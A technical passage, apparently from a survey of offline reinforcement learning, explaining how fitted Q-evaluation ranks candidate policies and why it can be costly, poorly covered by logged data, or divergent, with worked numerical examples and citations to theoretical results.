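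Running times in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems* (2025) show the same multiplication for FQI, a related method. In a customer-support simulation, FQI fitted 120 regression trees per iteration and had to repeat all its iterations for every value on a grid. It took much longer than the other methods. A neural method also had to retrain for each value, but its running time was less sensitive than FQI's because it used a fixed number of updates. In the paper's emergency-department experiment, the running times were broadly similar.

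### Two-stage selection

Tang and Wiens propose running FQE only on promising candidates. They first score all *K* policies with a method that takes less compute, such as weighted importance sampling, and keep the best α. They then run FQE on those and pick the policy with the highest FQE score. The first method alone determines the choice when α = 1, and FQE alone determines it when α = *K*.

Keeping 24 of the 96 sepsis policies cuts the number of FQE regressions by three quarters, from 1,920 to 480, though the behaviour model requires one more. These are counts of regressions, not running times. In the experiment, two-stage selection had about the same regret as full FQE or less at every subset size, and its regret was lowest when it kept 24 or 48 policies.

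Filtering policies by importance sampling before running FQE can improve the choice even though importance sampling is noisier, probably because the two methods make different mistakes. If FQE overrates a poor policy because its critic extrapolates badly, that policy can rank first under FQE alone, but a low importance-sampling score may remove it before FQE is run. Averaging the two scores, or the two ranks, also gave regret comparable to FQE's, but it saves no computation because it requires an FQE run for every candidate.

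#### How often pruning loses the best policy

The worst reasonable case is a first stage that is no better than chance. If it keeps α of *K* policies at random, the probability that at least one of the truly best β survives is

$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{\beta-1}\frac{K-\alpha-i}{K-i}.$$

| Policies kept out of 96 | Keeps the best policy | Keeps one of the best 5 | Keeps one of the best 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
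| 12 | 12.5% | 49% | 76% |
| 24 | 25% | 77% | 95% |
| 48 | 50% | 97% | 99.9% |

Keeping a random quarter of the policies usually loses the best one but seldom loses all of the best ten. Whether losing the best one matters depends on how close those ten are in value. In the sepsis experiment, weighted importance sampling kept good policies more often than chance at every subset size, and FQE would have kept them even more often.

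These probabilities cover only the first stage. Tang and Wiens note that multiplying them by FQE's chance of picking the right survivor would be wrong, because both stages use the same validation data and their errors are not independent.

Pruning with a faster method is risky when that method ranks policies no better than chance, or only slightly better. With 500 validation episodes, two-stage selection had higher regret than FQE, probably because the importance weights were too noisy. With 1,000 or more, it matched FQE. Long episodes have the same effect as small samples. The dexmedetomidine study had an effective sample of 3 patients, which is too small to rank policies.

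If the best policy improves on the doctors by acting differently from them, it is also the policy most at risk of a misleading score. Few logged episodes resemble what it would do, so its importance-sampling score is based on little data and may be low by chance.

For robots, methods that usually take little compute may take a lot. Paine and colleagues chose FQE partly because the alternatives would have to predict camera images or compute importance weights for continuous actions. A learned model can also fail as tasks get larger. *DT²* ranked six policies on each of six simulated control tasks. On a pendulum, an ordinary environment model ranked them about as well as FQE, with a rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.76. On a four-legged robot, the model's correlation was −0.09 and FQE's was 0.94. These figures favor the model because they come from the best of five network designs for each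 task.

The critics left over from training need no further training, but using them to screen policies before FQE is risky. They gave the highest ratings to D4PG's humanoid policies, which were poor. D4PG supplied exactly a quarter of the candidates, so a first stage that kept the top quarter could have kept almost nothing but D4PG policies. FQE cannot correct this in the second stage because it ranks only the policies that remain.

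### Sharing work between policies

#### Savings that leave the scores unchanged

The regressions for a deterministic policy depend on it only through the action it takes in each logged next state, so a team can compute these *N* actions once and reuse them in every iteration. If two candidates take the same action in every logged next state, they have the same targets in every iteration and can share one critic. This can happen with neighbouring policies from one training run, especially in a problem with few distinct states.

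With continuous actions and stochastic policies, computing the targets can take more computation than fitting the Q-function to them. *DT²* averages predictions over 32 sampled actions for each next state, so a batch of 1,024 transitions needs 32,768 predictions for its targets and 1,024 for the fit. It copies its target network every five passes through the data. Storing the targets between copies would cut the target predictions to a fifth, but all five passes would then use the same sampled actions.

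The 96 sepsis critics have about 2.9 million weights in total, so a single graphics processor can hold them all and train them in parallel.

#### A shared representation

In the linear case, sharing work across policies leaves little computation for each one. In the estimate θ̂ = (Σ̂ − γ*Ĉ*)⁻¹*b̂*, only *Ĉ* depends on the policy, so a team can compute Σ̂ and *b̂* once. With *N* transitions and *d* features, each further policy takes about *Nd*² multiplications to build *Ĉ* and on the order of *d*³ to solve the equations, with no iterations. For 200,000 transitions and 100 features, this is about 2 billion multiplications per policy, and 96 policies would take an ordinary processor minutes at most.

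*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* reports run times for its own estimator, which is not FQE but gives an idea of how long fitting takes when the features are fixed and only their weights are fitted. Each fit took 1.4 to 2.3 seconds on about 20,000 transitions from a robot-arm task, including the time to build the features and train a small auxiliary network. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of transitions.

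The features may suit some candidates better than others. If they come from one candidate's network, they may distinguish the states that matter to that policy better than those that matter to the other candidates. The errors then differ between policies, which can change their ranking.

#### Warm starts and fewer iterations

FQE can start from the critic of a similar policy instead of from zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, if every regression is perfect, FQE needs 459 iterations to reduce an error of 1 to 0.01, but only 230 if the similar policy's critic starts with an error of 0.1.

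Stopping FQE too soon after a warm start pulls the scores of neighbouring policies together. Suppose one policy earns 1 at every step and another earns 1.1, so their true values are 100 and 110. If FQE for the second policy starts from a perfect critic of the first and runs for 50 iterations, it gives 103.95. The order is still right, but regression noise can reverse it more easily because the gap has shrunk from 10 to about 4. Starting from the candidate's own training critic is worse, because FQE may then leave that critic's inflated values unchanged.

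Running fewer iterations reduces computation proportionally. Running 10 iterations instead of 20 would have halved the computation for the sepsis policies, apparently with little increase in regret. A team could also run two or three iterations for every policy, drop the lowest scorers and continue with the rest, but this could eliminate good policies whose rewards come late.

#### One critic for all policies

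The critic could also take a description of the policy as an input, *Q*(*s*, *a*, φ(π)). After training on some policies, it could score a new one without further fitting. *Value function estimation using conditional diffusion models for control* (2023) describes this possibility and calls conditioning on the policy a hard problem. One option is to number the policies, which is compact but imposes an order that may be meaningless. Another is to describe each policy by a sequence of the states and actions it produces.

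*Functional Critics for Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that earlier critics of this kind mostly worked with small policy networks and simple control problems, and often learned from the complete returns of trial runs. It trains its own on stored transitions for several policies at once, with targets like those of FQE. It aims to improve policies rather than rank a fixed set. Ranking may be harder, because a critic that generalises smoothly across policies can miss a small change in behaviour that has a large effect on the return.

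In a simulator of cancer treatment, *DT²* runs FQE on five treatment plans and trains an environment model to reproduce both the logged transitions and FQE's ranking of the plans. The model then ranked 11 plans it had not been trained on, with a correlation of 0.50, against 0.40 for a model trained only to predict the transitions. This avoids training a new critic for each of the 11 plans, but a correlation of 0.50 is too low to choose a treatment by. It might at best serve for a first screening that keeps many of the plans.

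## How much must the logged data cover?

FQE is accurate only if every state-action pair that the evaluated policy reaches from the starting states appears reasonably often in the log. It does not matter how rarely other pairs appear.

The usual measure of this is the concentration coefficient. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it as a ratio:

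$$C_\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)}$$

Here *d*^*D* is the share of logged transitions with state *s* and action *a*, and *d*^π is the share of the policy's steps spent on that pair, with later steps discounted. A coefficient of 1 means that the log matches the policy exactly. The coefficient is infinite if the policy reaches any pair missing from the log.

In the earlier example with states S and L, suppose the doctors chose *a*, *b* and *c* equally often in S, and *y* on nine out of ten visits to L. Action *c* in S then makes up 25 percent of the log, and action *x* in L only 2.5 percent. Policy C spends 53 percent of its discounted steps on *c* in S and 47 percent on *x* in L, so its ratios are 2.1 and 18.9, the larger of which is its coefficient. Policies A and B are worse than C but better covered, with coefficients of 4, because each ends the episode at once with a common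 action.

For a close relative of FQE, Jiang and Xie prove an error bound that grows with the square root of *C*_π/*n*, where *n* is the number of transitions. A policy with *C*_π = 18.9 therefore needs 18.9 times as many transitions as one with *C*_π = 1 for the same guarantee.

### Why FQE does not need whole matching episodes

Jiang and Xie compare this condition with what importance sampling needs, using a problem with one state and two actions. The state always leads back to itself, and the behaviour policy picks each action half the time. A logged 20-step episode matches a given deterministic policy with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million, so 10,000 episodes contain about 0.01 matches on average. The same episodes contain 200,000 transitions, about 100,000 for each action. The concentration coefficient is 2 for any episode length.

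The error bound for importance sampling contains the largest ratio π(*a*|*s*)/π_b(*a*|*s*) raised to the power of the number of steps. Here that gives 2²⁰. If the policy took its preferred action with probability 0.525 instead of 1, the ratio would be 1.05 and its twentieth power only 2.7. Importance sampling therefore works for long episodes only when the policy chooses actions with almost the same probabilities as the doctors.

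FQE has this advantage only where the states appear often in the log. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* points to the combination lock as a problem where the advantage disappears. In a typical version, the states form a row, one action moves to the next state, and the other returns to the beginning. An agent that acts at random has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of advancing 20 states in 20 steps. The far end of the row is as rare in the log as a complete matching episode, so FQE, too, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the row's length.

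### Joining pieces of different episodes

To value action *c* in S, FQE combines records of patients who moved from S to L with records of other patients who received *x* in L. No patient needs to have received both treatments. This relies on the assumption that only the present state and action affect what happens next (the Markov property), so patients in L are interchangeable regardless of how they got there.

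A hidden variable can make FQE rank policies wrongly. Suppose that some logged patients reach L from another state, M, and that those who come from S are sicker in a way nobody recorded. After *x*, patients from S earn 1 and patients from M earn 9, and half the records of *x* come from each group. FQE averages these rewards to 5 and gives policy C a score of 4.5. C's true value for patients who start in S is 0.9, which is lower than the values of policies A (1.0) and B (1.5). FQE therefore ranks the worst policy first, and more data of the same kind would make C's score more precise without correcting it.

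Importance sampling over whole episodes would give the right answer here, because it would use only the patients who went from S to L and received *x*. Jiang and Xie note that it does not use states, so it still applies when the state is only partly observed. But it requires the correct probabilities of the doctors' choices, and a model fitted to the log will also get those probabilities wrong if the doctors reacted to signs that nobody recorded.

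The team could instead add the route into L to the state. This fixes the example, but it splits the records of *x* into two groups, leaving fewer in each. Adding more history splits them further. If the state held the patient's entire history, FQE would need records of whole matching sequences, as importance sampling does.

### The error bound term by term

Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of an FQE estimate after *K* iterations is at most

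$$\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,\big(2d_F+\varepsilon\big)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\,\bar C}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\right),$$

where *C̄* is the largest possible cost (or reward) of one step.

| Term | What it measures | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| β | How poorly the log covers the states and actions that policies can reach | A more varied log |
| *d_F* | Model misfit, the largest gap between a regression target and the closest function the model can represent | A better-suited model |
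| ε | Sampling error | Four times as many transitions for half the error |
| Last term | Error left by stopping after *K* iterations | More iterations |

The coefficient β is stricter than *C*_π. For each number of steps *m*, Le and colleagues take the largest density ratio that any sequence of *m* policies could produce, then average these ratios with weights (1−γ)²*m*γ^(*m*−1). The weights are largest about 10 steps ahead at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 100 steps ahead at 0.99. They also note that β is at most *LM* if no state ever becomes more than *L* times as common as it is in the log and the behaviour policy gives every action a probability above 1/*M*.

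The factor in front of the brackets is about 30 at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 995 at 0.99. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, coverage is perfect (β = 1), and the misfit is 0.05. At 0.9, the misfit alone adds 3 to the bound, and a policy's value is at most 10. At 0.99, the misfit adds 99.5 and a policy's value is at most 100, so the bound allows almost any estimate.

The other terms are just as conservative. At a discount factor of 0.99, it takes 1,970 iterations to bring the last term below 1, although 459 would be enough if the regressions were perfect. Limiting the sampling term to 10 with β = 4 requires ε to be about 0.005. For a critic with 30,000 weights, like those in the sepsis experiment, that means more than two billion transitions, even without the formula's constants and logarithms. Tang and Wiens still reached a rank correlation of 0.89 with at most 200,000 transitions.

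The bound shows which sources of error more data will reduce. Extra transitions shrink ε but not the misfit, and poor coverage multiplies both. A higher discount factor also increases the bound. The bound can't predict the error on a particular problem, because it allows for the worst environment that satisfies its assumptions. It also can't show which candidates have better coverage and so more reliable estimates, because β covers every possible policy and is the same for all candidates.

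### Measuring coverage through the model's features

A model can sometimes make up for missing records. Suppose a log contains drug doses of 1, 2 and 3 units in equal numbers, and a policy always gives 4. The concentration coefficient is infinite. But if the outcome is a straight-line function of the dose, the three logged doses are enough to fit the line and find its value at 4.

*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* replaces the density ratio with a mismatch that depends on the features. For a discounted problem and *N* transitions, the error of linear FQE is of the order

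$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\nu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\nu}{N}},$$

where ν is the average feature vector over the policy's discounted visits and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the log. With the features (1, dose), the mismatch νᵀΣ⁻¹ν equals 1 + (*d* − 2)²/(2/3) for a policy that always gives dose *d*. It is 1 for a dose of 2, the average in the log, 7 for a dose of 4 and 97 for a dose of 10. A dose of 4 therefore takes seven times as many records as a dose of 2 for the same accuracy. All this relies on the line being straight beyond 3 units, which the log cannot confirm.

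The features can also make coverage worse than it looks. In an example from the same paper, the policy earns a reward of 1 per step in one state and 0 in the other, and the log visits both equally often. Under the logged actions, the two states have feature vectors (*z*, 1−*z*) and (1−*z*, *z*), which become identical as *z* approaches 1/2. The mismatch is 1 + 1/(2*z*−1)², which is 5 at *z* = 0.75 and 26 at *z* = 0.6.

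Duan and Wang's analysis assumes Bellman completeness, which means that the model can represent every regression target. Under this assumption, errors add up over the steps of an episode instead of multiplying, provided that *N* is large enough compared with the number of features times the cube of the horizon. They also prove that no other estimator can do much better. The proof compares two environments that are hard to tell apart using the logged data, but in which the policy's value differs by about as much as the error bound for FQE, so any estimator must be wrong in at least one of them.

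Unlike β, the mismatch can be estimated for each candidate from the log. The paper uses it to build a valid but wide confidence bound. With 10 features, 200,000 transitions, 20 steps, rewards between 0 and 1, perfect coverage and a regularisation weight of 1, the 95 percent bound exceeds 100, while the largest possible return is 21. The mismatch itself is more useful for identifying the candidates with the weakest support in the data.

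#### Extensions to other models

*Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* extends the linear result to smooth nonlinear models. Yin and colleagues give the corresponding coverage condition, which uses the gradient of the model with respect to its parameters in place of the features. The logged data must vary in every direction of that gradient. *A Fine-grained Analysis of Fitted Q-evaluation* (2024) extends the analysis to models without a fixed number of parameters.

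The paper on differentiable models also explains why the largest ratio is often too strict a measure. If the policy's visits and the log follow two bell curves with the same spread but different centres, the largest ratio is infinite, because the ratio grows without limit in one tail. The average of the squared ratio over the log is finite and equals e^(*g*²), where *g* is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. This is 2.7 for a gap of one, 55 for a gap of two and about 8,100 for a gap of three. Moderate differences from the log are therefore manageable, but larger ones soon require an impractical amount of data.

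Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, drop the completeness condition and assume only that the policy's true Q-function is linear in the features. They study LSTD-Q, the direct formula for the linear case, which inverts the matrix Σ − γ*C*. The smallest singular value of this matrix does not by itself reliably measure LSTD-Q's accuracy, because multiplying all features by 10 multiplies that value by 100 without changing the fitted function.

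Their alternative, feature-dynamics coverage, starts from the average features of the starting states. It repeatedly applies the best linear prediction of the next step's features, adds up the discounted results, and compares the sum with the features in the log. The definition uses the starting states because a policy's score depends on the critic's accuracy only in the direction of their average features. In the tabular case, the measure becomes the sum of *d*^π(*s*, *a*)²/*d*^*D*(*s*, *a*) over all pairs. For policy C, this sum is 10.1, while the largest ratio is 18.9.

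Two other papers remove the completeness condition by changing the algorithm, but their methods still need coverage. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* weights each regression towards the states and actions that the policy visits. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* uses complete episodes instead of separate transitions.

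### What a network does outside the data

A neural network returns a value for any state and action, but for pairs missing from its training data, that value depends on the function it fitted to other pairs. The straight line in the dose example is at least a stated assumption. A network's behaviour beyond the data follows from its design, initial weights and training, and nobody chose that behaviour with the missing actions in mind.

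The FQE target then spreads the error. Suppose a problem has a single state that always leads back to itself, the log contains only action *y*, and the policy always plays *x*. The two actions are equally good, but the network always values *x* at 1 more than *y*. Each target is *r* + γ*Q*(*s*, *x*), so the fitted value of *y* satisfies *Q*(*s*, *y*) = *r* + γ(*Q*(*s*, *y*) + 1). At a discount factor of 0.9, this makes *y* too high by 9 and *x*, which determines the policy's score, too high by 10. At 0.99, the errors are 99 and 100.

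Every regression in this example fits the log perfectly. The training loss does not reveal the mistake because the mistake concerns an action with no targets. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (2026) makes the general point for FQI that a good fit on the logged actions cannot limit the error at policy actions outside them.

The error in the score is smaller when the poorly covered action comes only once, late in an episode. An error of 1 made five steps after the start adds 0.59 to the score at a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.95 at 0.99.

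### Why value-based policies seek out rare actions

A value-based policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the estimates are noisiest where there is least data. Suppose a state has eight equally good actions. Doctors chose one of them 1,000 times and each of the other seven 10 times, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1. The average reward has a standard error of 0.03 for the common action and 0.32 for each rare one. The common action has the highest average only if all seven rare ones fall below it, which happens about 1 percent of the time. So the policy picks a rare action in about 99 percent of such states, although rare actions make up 6.5 percent of the records.

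Each rare action accounts for 10 of the 1,070 records, so the density ratio at that state is 107 for the policy that picks it. A held-out log would remove the bias from choosing the action that looked best by chance, but it would probably have only about ten records of that action, so the FQE score would be right on average but very noisy.

A policy that imitates the doctors would mostly choose the common action, so its ratio would be close to 1. This helps explain why FQE ranked the imitating policies of Paine and colleagues well but had trouble with D4PG's humanoid policies. Training methods that penalise unfamiliar actions make their policies easier to rank for the same reason. But staying close to the log can also rule out the largest improvements.

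### What poor coverage does to a ranking

A policy's score includes the critic's errors along the policy's path, so errors on a stretch that all candidates share raise or lower all their scores together. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 9 and 8, and all pass through the same poorly recorded first hour, where the critics overrate them by 2. Their scores are 12, 11 and 10, which is still the right order. If the third policy later uses a treatment that the log hardly contains, and its critic overrates that by another 3, its score rises to 13, the highest of the three. A team that can trial only one policy would then choose one worth 8 instead of 10.

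Cancellation is seldom exact, because every candidate has its own critic, and each training run adds errors of its own.

The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a large error of its own. If each of 50 policies independently had a 2 percent chance of a score high enough to beat the best one, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. Underrating a mediocre policy does no harm, but overrating a poor one can put it at the top. One such mistake ruins a choice based on the highest score alone, whereas it takes up only one place in a shortlist of five.

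One response is to rank policies by the lower end of a confidence interval, which penalizes poorly covered candidates. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020) found in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* that this does not always reduce regret. Suppose policy A's value is estimated at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and policy B's at 12 with a standard deviation of 4. One standard deviation below the estimates, A has 9 and B has 8, so A ranks first. But if the uncertainties are normal, independent and correctly stated, B is the better policy with probability 0.69, and the expected regret is 0.8 for choosing B and 2.8 for choosing A.

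Yang and colleagues instead estimate a probability distribution for each policy's value, draw many sets of values from these distributions, and choose the ranking that does best on average by whichever measure the team cares about. A team that wants low regret might choose B, while a hospital that mainly wants to avoid harm might still prefer A. The method depends on accurate uncertainty estimates, but extrapolation errors can be large even when the estimated uncertainty is small.

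### When selection is possible with few samples

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is no easier than estimating the value of each one.

Any reliable method for selecting policies can also be used to evaluate one. To evaluate a policy π, we add a new starting state with two actions. One ends the episode with a chosen reward *r*, and the other leads into the original problem, where π takes over. If the selection method picks the fixed reward, π is worth at most about *r*. If it picks π, the policy is worth at least about *r*. Repeating this with a new *r* halfway through the remaining range narrows down the value. For a value between 0 and 1, seven rounds reach a precision of 0.01. In the hardest cases, selection therefore can't need far less data than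 evaluation, because the selection method could be used to do the evaluation.

In those cases, with *A* actions and *H* steps, any reliable selection method needs on the order of *A*^(*H*−1)/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best candidate. For two actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 52 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound holds for every behaviour policy, so even a carefully designed log would not help without further assumptions. Selection can still be easy in particular problems. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even if their values are hard to estimate.

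Liu and colleagues note that FQE needs only a moderate number of samples if the log covers all the candidate policies and the model is suitable. The log does not have to cover the best possible policy, which selection by Bellman error requires. Adding candidates that the log covers requires little extra data, because the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 1,000 candidates at 95 percent confidence takes about 1.9 times as much data, since ln(1,000/0.05) is 9.9 and ln(10/0.05) is 5.3.

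Their experiments on two small control problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a two-link arm, fit this account. When they generated the log so that it covered every candidate, FQE had low regret with about 1,000 episodes. With a log that also had many near-optimal episodes, it did worse on a randomised version of the pole task, often because it greatly overestimated the value of a single candidate. Choosing among FQE's top ten candidates by estimated Bellman error did consistently well, better than either method alone. On logs from two Atari games, where nobody had controlled the coverage, neither FQE nor the Bellman-error method consistently beat a random choice.

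## Why can the estimates diverge or settle on wrong values?

Coverage alone does not make FQE accurate. The model must also be able to represent the target of every regression, which is a stronger demand than being able to represent the policy's true Q-function. Theorists call the weaker property realizability. The stronger one is Bellman completeness: for every function *f* that the model can represent, it can also represent

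$$(\mathcal{T}^{\pi}f)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma f(s',\pi(s'))\mid s,a\big],$$

which is the exact target that follows *f*. With a complete model and enough data, each regression returns its target, and the largest error shrinks by the factor γ in every round. Jiang and Xie note that FQE can diverge with a model that is only realizable, even with unlimited data and perfectly solved regressions.

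A problem with two states shows the difference between realizability and completeness. State s₁ always leads to s₂, and s₂ leads back to itself. Each state has one action, all rewards are 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, so both states are worth 0. The model is linear with a single weight, *w*, and its only feature is twice as large in s₂, so it gives s₁ the value *w* and s₂ the value 2*w*. Setting *w* to 0 gives the true values, so the model is realizable. For any other *w*, the target is 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w* in both states. The model is not complete, because it cannot give both states the same value unless that value is 0.

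Enlarging a model can break completeness. In this problem, a model that can only output 0 is complete, because the target that follows 0 is 0. Adding the functions (*w*, 2*w*) breaks completeness, because the model must then represent their targets too, and it cannot represent all of them. Giving each state its own free parameter restores completeness. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* points out that a larger model can reduce the usual approximation error while making completeness worse. A bigger network may therefore not fix FQE scores that a team distrusts, even though in ordinary regression a larger model can only reduce the gap to the best possible fit.

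For a model with finitely many functions, completeness implies realizability. If the first function is in the model, completeness keeps every successive exact target in the model too. These targets converge to the true Q-function, and because they can take only finitely many values, they must eventually equal it, so the model contains the true Q-function.

### When each regression makes the error larger

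Suppose the log contains only transitions from s₁. Each regression then fits every record perfectly but multiplies *w* by 1.8. After 20 rounds, *w* is about 127,000 if it started at 1 and about −127,000 if it started at −1, so the critic's random initial weights would decide whether this policy ranked first or last. Starting at 0 prevents this growth only if the logged rewards average exactly 0. If recording noise makes them average 0.01, *w* reaches 1,594 after 20 rounds.

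Adding records from s₂ does not necessarily stop the growth. If a share *p* of the records comes from s₁, the regression picks the new value *w′* that minimises *p*(*w′* − 1.8*w*)² + (1 − *p*)(2*w′* − 1.8*w*)², which gives

$$w'=\frac{1.8\,(2-p)}{4-3p}\,w.$$

The factor in front of *w* is below 1 only when *p* is below 1/3. In the table, the policy starts in s₁, so it spends 10 percent of its discounted steps there and 90 percent in s₂.

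| Share of records from s₁ | Concentration coefficient | Factor per round | An initial error of 1 after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.08 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.52 | 1.4 billion |
| 1 | Infinite | 1.8 | 5.8 trillion |

The estimates diverge when the log is split evenly between the two states, even though such a log covers the policy very well, with a concentration coefficient of only 1.8. They converge when the log has the same mix of states as the policy, at *p* = 0.1.

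The estimates can grow because the model is fitted on the logged states, but its targets use the values of the states that follow them. Fitting a linear model to the targets by least squares never increases their average squared value over the log. But the targets themselves replace the value of each logged state with 0.9 times the value of the next state. If the next states have larger values than the logged ones, as s₂ does here, this can increase the average by more than the discount shrinks it.

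The estimates can't diverge when the regressions weight states by the policy's own discounted visits, but they may when the regressions weight states as the log does. If β is the discount used to count the policy's visits, a state is at most 1/β times as common among the next states as among the visited states themselves. The average square of the next-step values is therefore at most 1/β times the average square of the current ones. Discounting multiplies this by γ², and taking the square root shows that each regression scales the values by a factor of at most γ/√β. With β = γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.95, so the regressions contract. The actual factor in the example is 0.92.

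### Estimates that converge to the wrong value

When the model cannot represent the true values exactly, FQE can converge to a poor approximation even though a good one exists. Suppose the rewards are now −0.7 in s₁ and 0.2 in s₂. The true values are then 1.1 and 2.0, which *w* = 1 would match to within 0.1. FQE converges to 1.04 and 2.07 when *p* = 0.1, to 1.75 and 3.5 when *p* = 0.3, and to 3 and 6 when *p* = 0.32.

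A small misfit grows this way because each regression's errors enter the targets for the next one, and they last for more rounds when the discount factor is closer to 1. With a log where *p* = 0.3, this policy, which is worth 1.1, would rank above a candidate that is worth 1.5 and whose estimate is exact. The run would look normal because the estimates stop changing.

### What no algorithm can do

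LSTD, the direct formula for linear models, avoids the divergence in the original example. It solves for the *w* that another round would leave unchanged, which is 0 for almost any log. At a discount factor of 0.9, the formula fails only when *p* is exactly 1/3, because each round then multiplies *w* by 1 and every *w* is a solution. Perdomo and colleagues use the same two-state problem to distinguish the two methods, but they overlook this exception and describe the formula as working for every mix of data and every discount factor.

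For linear models that can represent the true Q-function, they prove exactly when each method works. FQE needs the powers of the matrix γΣ⁻¹*C* to shrink towards zero. In the two-state problem, this matrix is a single number, the factor in the table. If the powers grow, the variance of FQE's estimate grows exponentially with the number of rounds. LSTD only needs Σ − γ*C* to be invertible.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that completeness guarantees shrinking powers, as does a condition they call low distribution shift, which limits how much larger the next-step features can be than the logged ones. Neither condition is necessary, since the two-state problem at *p* = 0.3 satisfies neither and FQE still converges.

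When the inverse does not exist, no method that relies on the same averages can succeed, even with unlimited data. A small variation on the example shows why. Suppose the model gives s₁ the value 0.9*w* and s₂ the value *w*, and the log contains only s₁, with reward 0. If the unknown reward in s₂ is *r*, the true values are 9*r* and 10*r*, which the model can represent for any *r*. But the log is the same for every *r*, and every *w* fits it perfectly, so FQE returns the *w* it started from, however many rounds it runs.

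In other problems, the log contains enough information in principle, but only if it is impossibly large. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that estimating a policy's value with constant accuracy can take on the order of (*d*/2)^*H* records, where *d* is the number of features and *H* the number of steps. This holds even when the features can represent the Q-function of every policy and the data are spread as evenly over the features as possible, conditions that would make ordinary regression easy.

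The construction has *d*/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step, and the log contains only the ordinary states. The special state's features combine those of the ordinary states, scaled so that its value is √(*d*/2) times the value of an ordinary state under the action that leads to the next special state. The policy starts in a special state and visits only special states. The policy's value is either 0 or 1, and the log's only evidence of which value is correct is the average reward at the last step.

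With 8 features and 20 steps, that reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one case, and +1 with probability 0.5000005 in the other. Telling the two apart takes about a trillion records. FQE's estimate is right on average, but FQE amplifies noise, and the resulting variance makes the estimate useless. At the last step, its error is about 1/√*N* for *N* records. Each time the fit is extended to the special state, the error doubles, and the doubled error enters the targets one step earlier. After 20 steps, the error is about a million times larger.

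Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that avoid these problems: completeness, and logged data close enough to the policy's own distribution. For the second condition, they compare the squared size of the features the policy encounters next with the squared size of the logged features at step *h*, and define *C_h* as the largest ratio of the first to the second in any direction. Their bound on the squared error contains the product of these ratios over all steps. Over 20 steps, this product is 6.7 if every ratio is 1.1, and about a million if every ratio is 2.

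Although the special states are missing from the log, lack of coverage is not the only difficulty. Later work by Dylan Foster and others, which Perdomo and colleagues cite, shows that even with a realizable model and a bounded concentration coefficient, the number of records needed grows with the number of states in the worst case. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* avoids this worst case by using whole episodes, and shows how to obtain completeness when the Q-functions are linear in the features.

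### Error growth with pre-trained features

Worst-case constructions may be a poor guide to real tasks, especially when a neural network has already learned good features. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* tested this on six simulated control tasks. It froze features from networks trained on the same tasks and used FQE to fit only the weights of a linear model. The logs mixed episodes from the evaluated policy with episodes from random or weaker policies. Most real settings are harder because few or no logged episodes come from the evaluated policy.

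On a simulated two-legged walker, FQE started with one million transitions from the evaluated policy. Adding transitions from random behaviour made its estimates worse, and the errors grew as more random data was added. Errors also grew on other tasks, with other sources of extra data, with tuned settings, and when the mismatch between the data and the evaluated policy was fairly mild.

Adding data can make FQE worse because it changes the regression weights. Suppose a log for the two-state problem has 100,000 records from s₁ and 900,000 from s₂, which matches the policy's own mix of states. Adding 350,000 records from s₁ raises *p* to 1/3, and FQE stops converging, even though the concentration coefficient rises only from 1 to 1.35.

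The experiment is weaker evidence about critics trained from scratch, because FQE can change their features as well as their final weights. But it suggests that teams should be wary of adding logs from very different policies to improve coverage.

### Reweighting the regressions

If FQE contracts under the policy's own visits, the natural repair is to make the log look like those visits. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* does this by changing only the weights of the records:

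1. Estimate the occupancy ratio for every logged state and action, which is its share of the policy's discounted visits divided by its share of the log.
2. Compute the usual FQE targets.
3. Multiply each record's squared error by its ratio and fit the regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the same ratios.

The method counts visits from starting states drawn from the log rather than from the states where episodes begin. For the evenly split two-state log, half the starting states are therefore s₁ and half are s₂. With a discount of 0.9, 5 percent of the counted visits are to s₁ and 95 percent are to s₂. Dividing by each state's share of the log gives weights of 0.1 and 1.9, which reduce the factor per round from 1.08 to 0.91. A higher discount for counting visits would make the regressions contract faster, but the weights usually vary more, which makes the fits noisier.

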